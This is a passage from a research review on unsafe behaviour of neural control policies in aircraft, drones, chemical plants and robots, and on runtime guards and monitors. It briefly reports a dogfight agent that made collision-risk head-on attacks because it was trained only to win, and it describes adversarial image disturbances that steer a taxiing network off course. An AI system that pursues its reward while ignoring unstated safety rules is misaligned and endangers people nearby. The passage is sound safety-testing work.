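They then searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline. At each step, a verification tool calculated which change to the image would alter the rudder command the most, within a set limit for each pixel. With a limit of 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found disturbances that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 seconds, and at 4%, in 11 seconds.

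At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left did not take it off the taxiway, but the search found disturbances that turned it right and then sharply left, so that it swung across the centreline and off the other side. When the researchers started the same disturbances at different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. With no dash in view at the right place, the network apparently relied more on the thin lines at the edges, which the disturbances had darkened.

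Random noise was much less effective. Even when the researchers tried 5,000 random disturbances at each step and kept the one that changed the command most, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. Neither result can be used to estimate how often a real taxiway would cause a failure, because real skid marks and puddles are neither random noise nor designed using knowledge of the network. Knowing about the weakness at the gaps is more useful, because an engineer can respond by adding training images from there or a second camera on the left wing.

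### Neural networks in flight tests

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning during flight. The network was meant to help pilots after damage or a mechanical failure. It added corrections to a conventional controller's commands and adjusted itself whenever the aircraft didn't respond as expected. Such a network is difficult to test in advance because it changes in flight in response to the failure.

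NASA therefore put what it called a floating limiter on the network's output. The limiter allowed corrections only within a window around their recent values. The window could move only slowly, so a sudden jump in the output had little immediate effect. If the output kept reaching the edge of the window, the system switched the network off and left the conventional controller in charge.

In one set of flights, NASA simulated a jammed control surface on the tail and had pilots fly in formation with another aircraft. With the network on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep amplifying each other. This side effect was measured on a real aircraft, though it didn't lead to an accident. The limiter couldn't be expected to prevent it, since the network's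 corrections can stay inside the window and still interact badly with a pilot.

More recent flights have used the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and accept commands from experimental software. The US defence research agency DARPA used it in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), eight companies first entered software agents in simulated dogfights, and in 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced human pilot. Developers in the programme later flew an agent on the X-62A several times against simulated opponents.

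The winner of the 2020 contest often attacked head-on with its gun, according to press coverage at the time. US Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because of the risk of collision, but the contest was simulated and its rules allowed them. The agent's behaviour shows why a policy trained only to win has to be given the safety rules separately before it flies near another aircraft.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A had flown 21 test flights with learned agents between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. This statement comes from the agency that ran the programme and covers only the dogfights, not the rest of the flights. Even 21 flights without any intervention would be statistically compatible with a need to intervene on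 about 13% of flights.

The developers also kept changing the software, and a clean record with one agent is little evidence that a new one is safe. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team from the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a new type of network for live flight within six months, whereas training for ACE could take years.

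The conditions of such tests also make a serious failure unlikely. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes the precautions for a planned test in which a neural controller flies an aircraft in formation with another. Human pilots fly to and from the test area. The test takes place only in clear weather and within altitude limits that rule out hitting the ground. Engineers try every scenario in simulation beforehand. The aircraft stay far enough apart for a safety pilot to recover if the controller breaks a limit. A policy that works under these conditions may still fail in cloud or near the ground.

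Researchers have also combined the X-62A with guards that override unsafe commands. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a guard kept a simulated X-62A within its limits while a network trained by reinforcement learning flew it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting the same type of guard on the real aircraft.

### Drones and spacecraft

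Small drones provide better evidence about crashes because researchers can accept losing a few. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In 2022 it raced against three human champions on a real course and won 15 of 25 races. Its developers attributed four of the ten losses to collisions with the opponent, four to collisions with a gate, and two to the drone being slower.

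If the specification is "never hit anything", the drone violated it in at least eight of 25 races. The four gate collisions are the clearer failures, since the human pilot may have caused some of the others. Racing also encourages flying close to the gates, because the reward favours speed and a slightly wider turn can lose the race. The same drone would probably crash less often if its developers trained it to inspect a bridge, so the rate reflects racing more than neural policies in general.

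There is even less evidence of unsafe behaviour in spacecraft. The verification tools left the docking benchmark undecided, so it should not be counted as a failure.

### Did AI cause the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Shi and colleagues cite only a Mashable article blaming these crashes on "aggressive and riskier AI" as evidence that neural policies in aerospace have behaved unsafely.

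Official investigators identified a different kind of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle is too large.

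Engineers had written the rule by hand. In simplified form, it was:

if the measured angle of attack is above a limit, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, move the tail to push the nose down

One activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

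The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor in use on the Lion Air flight read 21 degrees too high because it was miscalibrated during an earlier repair. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped shortly after take-off to about 75 degrees, which was physically implausible.

Feedback couldn't correct such an error. Suppose the limit is 15 degrees and the true angle is 5 degrees, but the sensor reads 26. Pushing the nose down lowers both the true angle and the reading, but the reading falls below the limit only when the true angle is below −6 degrees. Until then, the rule keeps pushing the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up 21 times before the crash, according to Embedded Artistry's *What can software organizations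 learn from the Boeing 737 Max saga*.

MCAS therefore had no learned component in the path to the actuator, which answers the first attribution question. It had no training data or learned parameters. Given the same inputs, it would do the same thing on every flight, and engineers could read the rule it followed. This also answers the second question, because the harmful command came from conventional code acting on a false measurement.

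MCAS met its own specification, but the aircraft violated a more important one, the principle in aviation rules that no single failure should be catastrophic. Gates (2019) reported in the *Seattle Times* that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA had several crucial flaws. The analysis gave the maximum movement of the tail as 0.6 degrees instead of 2.5, and didn't account for MCAS's ability to start again each time the pilots responded. Travis (2019), in *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer*, criticised the failure to compare the two sensors. Boeing's redesign compares them and keeps MCAS from acting if their readings differ too much.

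The wording of the Mashable headline probably comes from a *New York Times* investigation. Slashdot's *NYT: Deadly 'Misguided Assumptions' Were Built Into Boeing's 737 Max* summarises the investigation, which said that Boeing had made "the system more aggressive and riskier" about a year before it finished the aircraft. The original version had used at least two types of sensor, and the final one used just one. Mashable's headline has the same two adjectives but says "AI" where the *Times* said "system". If Mashable was reporting on this investigation, it added the description of the system as AI.

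Like Mashable, Dhar's *Machines Make Mistakes* discussed the 737 Max crashes under the heading of artificial intelligence, although it described the software, MCAS, as an automated anti-stall feature. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says MCAS can count as an AI system because it adjusted the aircraft's behaviour autonomously. That definition is broad enough to include an ordinary autopilot. It may be reasonable for a monitor of harm caused by automation, but it makes the monitor a poor source for claims about neural networks.

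The crashes are still relevant to designers of neural controllers, because a network that received the same false reading from a single sensor could have made the same mistake. But they are not evidence that neural policies are unsafe, and they are the only aerospace example Shi and colleagues give. The simulated failures of ACAS Xu and TaxiNet would have supported their claim much better.

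## What unsafe behaviour is documented in factories and process plants?

Factories rarely let a neural network operate their valves. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, write that most controllers in the chemical industry are of a much older type called PID. A PID controller computes its command from the error, the difference between a measurement and its target:

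command = usual command + a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of the error

Microsoft predicted in 2020 that half of industrial companies would adopt neural control by 2025, a forecast that Shi and colleagues repeat. But Brandner and Lucia describe no such change in chemical plants, so most evidence about neural policies in this field comes from simulated plants.

### Nine simulated systems

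*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compared learned and conventional controllers on nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, a steam condenser, a water tank and a wind turbine. Five used model predictive control, which predicts how the plant will respond and picks the best sequence of commands. The other four used PID or a similar method. The researchers trained replacements with several reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the best networks.

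Each controller was first tested on 100 random input signals. In seven of the nine systems, the conventional controllers met the main safety requirement at least as well as the learned ones, and they did better on the wind turbine and automatic parking. In the other two, the water tank and the steam condenser, the PID controller overshot its target and broke the limit.

Four falsification methods then searched for violations, with 30 trials per method and up to 300 simulations per trial. For each learned controller, the table gives the number of successful trials from the method that had the most.

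| System | Requirement | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Error at most 0.5 near the end of the run | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Steam condenser | Pressure error at most 0.5 near the end of the run | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Engine fuel control | Fuel mixture within 20% of its target | 11 | 0, 30, 30 |
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance | 16 | 1, 25, 9 |
| Lane keeping | Offset at most 0.85 | 30 | 0, 30, 30, 30 |
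| Automatic parking | Error at most 1 | 0 | 30, 30 |

These search results show that the choice of training algorithm can matter as much as the choice between a network and a conventional controller, although they aren't failure rates. In lane keeping, no search found a failure in the network trained with DDPG, while the networks from three other algorithms failed in all 30 trials of at least one search method. In parking, DDPG produced one of the two networks that failed in the first simulation of every trial.

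Song and colleagues suspect that reward design explains some of the weak results. The parking and wind turbine tasks have several requirements or commands, and a reward can favour one requirement at the expense of the others.

The comparison favoured the networks, because the researchers selected them from many variants but used the conventional controller supplied with each simulated system. An engineer who spent as long retuning the condenser's PID constants might well have removed its overshoot.

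Combining neural and conventional controllers gave mixed results. Song and colleagues recommend switching between them according to the state of the plant, which worked well in most of their tests. On the chemical reactor, however, this switching controller failed in up to 11 of 30 trials, although no search had found a failure in any of the networks alone. A version that chose between the two at random once a second failed in up to 30 of 30. Apparently, the conventional controller caused some of the violations and abrupt switching caused more.

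### One plant in detail

A steam condenser is a sealed vessel in a power station where cooling water turns steam back into liquid. Its controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure at a target, but cannot control how much steam arrives. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) tested a simulated condenser with a neural controller they had trained to imitate a conventional one. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5, in the model's units, for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01 kg/s.

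Suppose the pressure in a much simplified condenser changes every second by five times the difference between the steam arriving and the steam condensing, both in kg/s. A cooling command that condenses 3.99 kg/s is correct while steam arrives at the same rate. If the flow rises to 4.01 kg/s and the policy repeats its command, the pressure climbs by 0.1 per second and goes from 87.3 to the upper limit of 87.5 in two seconds. If the policy instead corrects the cooling after one second, and the pressure stops rising at once, the pressure stays 0.1 below the limit and the robustness value is +0.1.

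Violations were harder to find in the full model. With the steam flow held constant at its lowest, middle or highest value, the pressure stayed within its band, and the robustness value was at least +0.17. Only a flow that varied during the run could push the pressure out. Two ordinary search methods, random sampling and simulated annealing, found no such flow in 50 attempts each, averaging 600 simulations per attempt.

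Yaghoubi and Fainekos then added a step that uses approximations of the plant's equations to find small changes in steam flow that would move the pressure towards its limit. With this step, both searches succeeded in all 50 attempts. Random sampling needed an average of 87 simulations, and simulated annealing needed 62.

The violations were tiny. The average robustness value was about −0.002, so the pressure left its 0.5-wide band by less than half a percent of the band's width. No operator would worry about a pressure of 87.502. But each search stopped at the first violation it found, so the results don't show how far outside the band the pressure could go.

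### Safer, or harder to test?

Song and colleagues found no violations by the condenser's learned controllers, but none of their four search methods used the plant's equations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's ordinary searches also found no violations, even though some existed. Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested a different network, so this doesn't prove that Song and colleagues' networks can fail, but it is a good reason not to treat Song and colleagues' results as proof of safety.

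A later test of the condenser got nearly the opposite result. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested learned controllers from four algorithms and found violations in 24 to 29 of 30 trials. For DDPG, Song and colleagues found no violations in 30 trials with simulated annealing, while Yusuf and Gaaloul found them in 26, using the same search tool and the same maximum of 300 simulations.

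Much of the difference probably comes from the specification. Yusuf and Gaaloul required a pressure between 87 and 87.5, whereas Song and colleagues allowed an error of 0.5 in either direction, a band twice as wide. The networks or the range of steam flows may also have differed.

The PID controller failed in all 30 of Yusuf and Gaaloul's trials, after an average of 0.2 seconds of searching, compared with 59 to 86 seconds for the learned controllers. Yusuf and Gaaloul take this as a sign that existing tests work less well on learned controllers, but the learned controllers could equally be harder to push over the limit because they control the pressure better. I would not dismiss this second explanation for the condenser, because the PID controller also broke the limit in Song and colleagues' random runs, which used no search method.

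### Violations per batch

Brandner and Lucia counted the violations that occurred in ordinary simulated operation, without searching for them. They simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches. The reaction releases heat, so the policy must add raw material fast enough to finish the batch but slowly enough for the cooling to keep up. It sets the raw material's feed rate and the temperatures of two water streams. One limit applies to the temperature the contents would reach if the cooling failed.

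Of 288 networks trained with different settings and given 50 batches each, only 58 finished every batch within five hours. All but two of those broke a limit in at least 5% of the states they passed through. The best network broke a limit in 1.54% of states, which is about six violations per batch, with little variation between batches. Nearly every batch would therefore violate a specification that requires the process to always stay within its limits.

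The reward already included a high penalty for breaking a limit, so a missing penalty can't explain these results. Brandner and Lucia got much better results when PID controllers commanded the plant and the network only filled in 14 numbers in an operating recipe, such as target temperatures and PID constants. Three networks trained this way broke no limits in 50 batches each, and their batches finished more than an hour sooner, on average, than those run with a fixed recipe. By the 3/n rule, each network could still break a limit in up to 6% of batches.

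Some training methods set a limit on violations instead of only penalising them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that this limit applies to the average over many runs and doesn't rule out individual violations. If a reactor is allowed to spend an average of one minute per batch above its maximum temperature, a policy that overheats it for 100 minutes in one batch out of 100 stays within the limit.

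In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learned controller for a university's chillers delivered about 10% more cooling per unit of electricity than a rule-based one. It also let the chillers' load fall below its lower limit more often, for short periods when the campus needed little cooling. Temperatures stayed within their limits, so the likely harm is wear on the machines, not danger to people.

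Trials in real plants are rare. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and they reported stable operation. The controller's algorithm uses a different mathematical technique from neural networks, so it is not a neural policy. Even if there were no violations in those 35 days, the true rate could be as high as 9% of days under the 3/n rule.

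### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are neural policies that control robot arms directly. Most tests measure whether the robot completes its task, which is a poor guide to safety. An arm that knocks a knife off the table and then delivers a cup passes such a test despite violating any sensible safety specification, while an arm that freezes above the cup fails without harming anything.

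VLATest, a program from 2024, generates simulated scenes for such models, varying the lighting, the camera position, the surrounding objects and the wording of the instruction. Its developers, who include some of the researchers behind the nine-system benchmark, tested seven models and concluded that none was robust enough for practical use. They measured task success, so the results show that the models were unreliable, but not how often they moved dangerously.

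SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, addresses safety more directly by assigning a cost to unsafe events in simulated household tasks and training the model to keep the expected cost below a ceiling. Its developers reported 84% less total cost than the best earlier method and a slightly higher success rate. The total depends on how they scored each event, so the remaining 16% is not an accident rate. Because the ceiling limits an average, it also has the weakness described in the process-control survey.

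Both results come from simulation. Tests on physical arms also usually report success rates. To measure safety, researchers would have to record contacts and forces in every run, including successful ones.

### Two factory accidents

The South Korean death that Shi and colleagues cite happened in November 2023 at a plant that packed vegetables for export. The victim worked for a company that installed robots and had come to check the robot. Its arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

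Police accounts largely settle the attribution questions. An investigator told the Associated Press that the machine was not an advanced robot with AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another official said that the man approached it holding a box, which may have triggered the arm, and rejected the idea that the robot had confused him with a box. This is the only official description, and it suggests that the machine was not running a neural policy, which contradicts the headline on which the citation rests. It is not, however, a technical report on the software.

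In 2021, an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas was working on robots that handled aluminium car parts. Two had been switched off, but a third was still running, and it pinned and injured him. The press reported the accident two years later. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the machine was an ordinary industrial arm made by Kuka and was unrelated to the company's humanoid robot. Musk had an interest in saying so, but no published evidence indicates that a neural network controlled the arm.

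In both cases, a person was within reach of a robot that could still move. Even a perfectly accurate controller might have made the same movement, because the violated requirement was to keep people out of reach while the robot had power.

### Humanoid robots

A neural policy is a more plausible cause when a humanoid misbehaves, because developers often train walking and balance by reinforcement learning. In September 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked at an engineer during a test. A learned balance policy, a programmed kick or a remote operator could have produced the movement. Without a record of the commands, the type of controller remains unknown, so the kick can't count as a documented failure of a neural policy.

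The evidence against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, consists of allegations in a lawsuit filed in November 2025 by Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety. He alleged that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure said that his claims were false and that it had dismissed him for poor performance.

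Figure says its robots use a vision-language-action model called Helix, but that doesn't establish what was controlling the robot beside the refrigerator. The allegation about skull fractures concerns the strength of the motors. If true, it shows how much harm a wrong command could do, but it isn't evidence of how often the policy issues one.

### Why there are so few documented injuries

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits harm largely through safeguards that work even when the robot's commands are wrong. A typical robot works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it through a separate safety circuit, even if the policy is commanding full speed. When someone has to work inside the fence and move the robot with manual controls, it may travel at no more than 250 mm/s, and only while that person holds down a switch.

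Robots that share a space with people need other protection, such as stopping the arm before a person can reach it. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 m and the arm about 0.25 m, so the robot must begin its stop while the person is at least 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for measurement errors. This calculation uses the arm's speed and brakes and doesn't depend on how the policy was trained.

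Another method is to limit contact force. The guidance for collaborative robots sets a limit of about 140 newtons for clamping a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg. Such limits have to account for the tool, because an arm holding a knife is dangerous even at low force.

Process plants have similar protection. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and separate shutdown systems can cut off a reactor's feed whatever its controller commands.

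The small number of known injuries is therefore weak evidence that neural policies issue safe commands. Few factories use such policies, and injury reports usually describe the machine and the wound rather than the software. Protection such as fencing can also keep injuries rare even when a policy often issues wrong commands, as long as the protection works and nobody bypasses it. A policy could drive a fenced-off arm into a workbench every day without hurting anyone, and the company would have little reason to publish the damage.

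This argument is weaker for humanoids because cutting the power to a standing robot can make it fall on someone. A standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation. If a neural policy does the balancing, it has to keep working during an emergency stop, so the safety of the stop depends on its commands.

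## Can a guard on the policy's output prevent violations?

A guard is a separate program between the policy and the actuators that is meant to stop wrong commands before they reach the machine, whereas a fence or a relief valve limits the harm those commands can do. At every step, the guard reads the state and the policy's command and checks whether the command could lead to a violation. If it could, the guard replaces it with a command from a simpler fallback controller. The guard needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so engineers can add one to a supplier's network that they can't inspect or retrain.

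Some guards adjust the policy's commands instead of replacing them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes a guard that sends an aircraft flying in formation the permitted command closest to the policy's own. Suppose the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from its leader, and the guard limits its closing speed, in feet per second, to a tenth of the remaining margin in feet. The limit is 50 feet per second when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its leader, and 10 when it is 600 feet away. If the policy commands 30 feet per second at 600 feet, the guard sends 10. The aircraft slows gradually, without the jolt of switching to another controller.

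### Two guards for a quadcopter

Shi and colleagues compare two guards for a simulated quadcopter. Both use a linear controller as the fallback, because it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the aircraft within its limits. The proof doesn't cover the neural policy, so each guard needs a rule for when to switch.

The older method, VRL, comes from Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a barrier certificate, a formula E that gives a number for every state and has three properties:

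1. E is above zero in every unsafe state.
2. E is zero or below in every state where a run can start.
3. While the linear controller is in charge, E never rises from one step to the next.

Under the linear controller, E therefore starts at or below zero and stays there, so the aircraft never reaches an unsafe state. The guard uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state that the policy's command would produce, then calculates E for that state. If E is zero or below, the guard lets the command through, since the linear controller could still take over safely afterwards. If E is above zero, the guard sends the linear controller's command instead.

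For the quadcopter, E is a polynomial with 15 terms. When the aircraft isn't rotating, E reaches zero at a tilt of about 60 degrees to either side, so the guard intervenes well before the specification's 90-degree limit.

Aegis, the newer method, makes no prediction. Its guard for the quadcopter calculates

linear command = −0.48 × angle − 1.29 × angular velocity

and sends this command if the policy's differs from it by more than 0.59. With an angle of 0.2 and an angular velocity of 0.1, the linear command is −0.096 − 0.129 = −0.225. A policy command of 0.5 differs by 0.725, so the guard replaces it with −0.225. A command of 0.3 would differ by 0.525 and pass.

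VRL's guard would probably have passed the 0.5 command as well, because its polynomial is about −15.6 in that state and a single command is unlikely to raise it above zero in one step. VRL checks where the command takes the aircraft, while Aegis checks only how far the command is from the linear one.

Aegis's rule takes less computation but is less well justified, because the proof covers the linear controller and not every command within 0.59 of it. Suppose the example car's fallback controller turns it left by 2 degrees per second for every metre it is right of centre, plus 1 degree per second for every degree it points to the right. The car points 0.2 degrees to the right, and the policy never steers. When the car reaches the line, at an offset of 0.85 m, the fallback command is a left turn of 2 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.9 degrees per second. A guard with a threshold of 2 still hasn't intervened,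 whereas one with a threshold of 1 would have done so once the offset passed 0.4 m.

Shi and colleagues find the threshold by running the system with different values and looking for one that gives no violations and few needless interventions. Because the threshold is based on these runs, a violation that never occurred in them could still get past it.

### Results on eight simulated systems

Shi and colleagues tested both methods on the quadcopter, two pendulums, two poles balanced on carts, two self-driving cars and a platoon of four cars. Each run lasted 5,000 steps. The table gives averages per 1,000 runs over the eight systems.

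| Setup | Runs with a violation | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 79 | – |
| VRL guard | 0 | 473 |
| Aegis guard | 0 | 313 |
| Aegis without refining the linear controller | 43 | 390 |
| Aegis with a random threshold | 117 | 642 |

Without a guard, the quadcopter's policy violated its specification in 182 of 1,000 runs, and the platoon's policy did so in 7. With either guard, no system had a violation. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3% on each system. The guards also rarely intervened. Aegis did so 313 times in five million steps.

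The two incomplete versions of Aegis did much worse. The full method starts with a standard linear controller and calculates the set of starting states from which the controller keeps the system within its limits forever. If this set leaves out any permitted start, the method adjusts the controller and checks again. For one pendulum, the first controller couldn't guarantee safety from a start at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second. The final controller's coefficients differed from the first's by only about 1%, but skipping the check and adjustment across the eight systems led to 43 violations per 1,000 runs.

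With a random threshold, the guarded systems failed more often than the policies did alone. Shi and colleagues point out that a high threshold lets unsafe commands through, but that shouldn't cause additional failures. Switching between two controllers may have caused some of the violations, as it apparently did in Song and colleagues' chemical reactor.

The Aegis guards also slowed the policies, which took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state without guards and 23.6 with them. The linear controllers took 25.1. The guards therefore removed most of the speed advantage that is one reason to use a neural policy. The size of the slowdown is surprising, because the guards intervened less than once every three runs on average. The settling tests may have used harder conditions than the safety runs.

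### What the proofs assume

Both methods require the safe region to be convex, meaning that every state on a straight line between any two safe states is also safe. Limits on speed or tilt meet this condition, but an obstacle in the middle of the road doesn't, because the car can pass on the left or the right but not in between.

Aegis also assumes that the plant is nearly linear, at least around its starting state:

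next state ≈ state + (A × state + B × command) × time step

A and B are fixed tables of numbers. The program finds them by changing each input by about one ten-billionth and measuring the response. The resulting approximation was almost exact in the simulator. No ordinary sensor on a real aircraft could detect such a small change, so engineers would have to estimate A and B another way and accept larger errors.

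The policies in these tests take at most seven numbers as input, and Shi and colleagues leave image inputs to future work. They mention another method that can produce guards for systems with hundreds of dimensions, but those guards occasionally let unsafe commands through.

### How a guard can fail

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* lists ways the formation-flying guard could send an unsafe command or none at all. Engineers foresaw these hazards for a hypothetical flight test on the X-62A or a modified Learjet, so the list doesn't show how often guards fail.

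A sensor error can defeat the guard if it affects both the policy and the guard. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s had to brake whenever an obstacle was less than 42.8 m away. If the sensor reads 10 m too far, the guard allows the car to continue until the true distance is 32.8 m. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, even though every command satisfies the guard's rule for the distance the guard received. The flight-test plan relies on a safety pilot to catch such errors, because the pilot can compare the view out of the window with the instruments.

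A correct measurement doesn't help if the guard's model of the plant is wrong. The car would crash in the same way if its brakes were weaker than the model assumed. Prebet and colleagues had this kind of mismatch when cars in their highway simulation exceeded the speeds their proof allowed. Errors can also occur where two programs connect. In one of the flight-test hazards, the guard sends a speed in feet per second to a component that takes knots. A command of 500 feet per second, or 296 knots, would then be read as 500 knots.

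A guard can also intervene too late. Suppose the aircraft is closing on its leader at 100 feet per second and can reduce that speed by 10 feet per second every second. It needs 500 feet to stop closing, so a guard that acts 400 feet before the limit can't prevent the violation. Even a rule that triggers early enough fails if the guard's calculation overruns its time slot and the corrected command arrives late.

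*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured the value of looking ahead in a simulation where a faulty planner could miss required checkpoints. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44%, the same as with no monitor. A guard that looked ahead only for driving hazards detected none of the faults, because a car can skip a checkpoint while driving safely and so break none of the guard's rules.

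The flight-test guard has a similar gap because it does not account for the turbulent wake behind the leading aircraft. A turn that avoids a collision could take the aircraft into the wake and cause a loss of control. The limiter on NASA's F-15 likewise had no rule against pilot-induced oscillation.

The fallback controller may also be unsafe. Some conventional controllers in Song and colleagues' tests broke their limits in every falsification trial, so switching to one of them would offer little protection. Sometimes no safe command exists, as could happen if a pilot turned the flight-test guard back on when the aircraft were already too close. The plan is to warn the pilot and, if the guard fails, hand control to the pilot. A driverless car would need a different plan because it has no driver to take over.

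Needless interventions are a milder failure, but they can lead people to weaken a guard. On one of the cart-and-pole systems, Aegis intervened 1,133 times in 1,000 runs, although the policy alone had violated its specification in only 47. If each intervention brakes hard, passengers and following drivers will notice. Uber delayed braking by one second in its test cars because it feared false alarms.

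### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The guards above check a command against a state they treat as correct. A monitor instead looks for signs that the policy cannot handle the situation, such as an unfamiliar image. If it finds one, it warns a driver or triggers a fallback.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and two colleagues, 2019) presented SelfOracle, an early example for driving. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal driving rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning sign.

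The engineer sets the alarm threshold by choosing how often normal images may exceed it, for example once in 10,000. At ten independent images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. In 72 simulations with changes such as rain, snow and darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate in normal driving was 1%.

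SelfOracle does not use the driving network's internal state. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this the main criticism of the method, since SelfOracle's own network and the driving network share only their training images. SelfOracle might raise an alarm over a strange billboard that doesn't affect the steering, and it might miss the nearly invisible pixel changes in Bouzidi and colleagues' attacks even when they do affect it.

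Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a monitor didn't need to read the driving network's internal numbers. A monitor's score was the probability that it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. For the driving planner VAD, a monitor that read the internal numbers scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's state, the driving instruction and the planned path scored 0.924. A failure here meant a planned path with a large average error, which need not lead to a crash.

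*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold while it is used with vision-language-action models. In simulation, the monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs. The rate rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift, a harder test in which failures also became more frequent.

The rule for adjusting the threshold strongly affected how many failures the monitor caught. In one set of tasks, the monitor caught 94% of failures when it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, with false alarms in 8.2% of successes. When it adjusted the threshold after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it caught only 29% of failures. This is probably because the second rule treats the high risk scores of failed runs as normal and raises the threshold.

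*ReAP* (2026), which presents another robot monitor, uses a score called balanced accuracy that makes this difference visible:

balanced accuracy = (share of failures caught + share of successes without an alarm) / 2

The first rule has a balanced accuracy of 93% and the second 64%, but this measure doesn't depend on how common failures are. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the first rule catches 47 failures but interrupts 78 successful runs, so most of its alarms are false. The second interrupts about five successful runs but misses 35 failures. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed failure would cause, such as a dropped cup or an injured person.

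An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. On one set of tasks, 48% of failing runs triggered an alarm before the time of the fastest successful run. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* notes that an alarm this early may still come after the failure has become unrecoverable. It gives no false-alarm rate for real robots, because the five runs available for calibration were too few to set the threshold.

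*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says monitors should check for more than unfamiliar images. They should also cover the surrounding context, the flow of data, the model's delays and its outputs. A monitor that checks only images would miss an ordinary image that arrived half a second late.

### Does a guard only move the problem?

A guard has the advantage that it can be far simpler than the policy. Aegis's quadcopter guard is six lines long, so engineers can check every line. Generating a guard took 112 seconds on average, and the time hardly grew with network size.

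VRL's proof still holds after developers retrain the policy, because it depends on the linear controller and the model of the plant, not on the network. Aegis's threshold would need new tests, because it is based on runs of the old policy.

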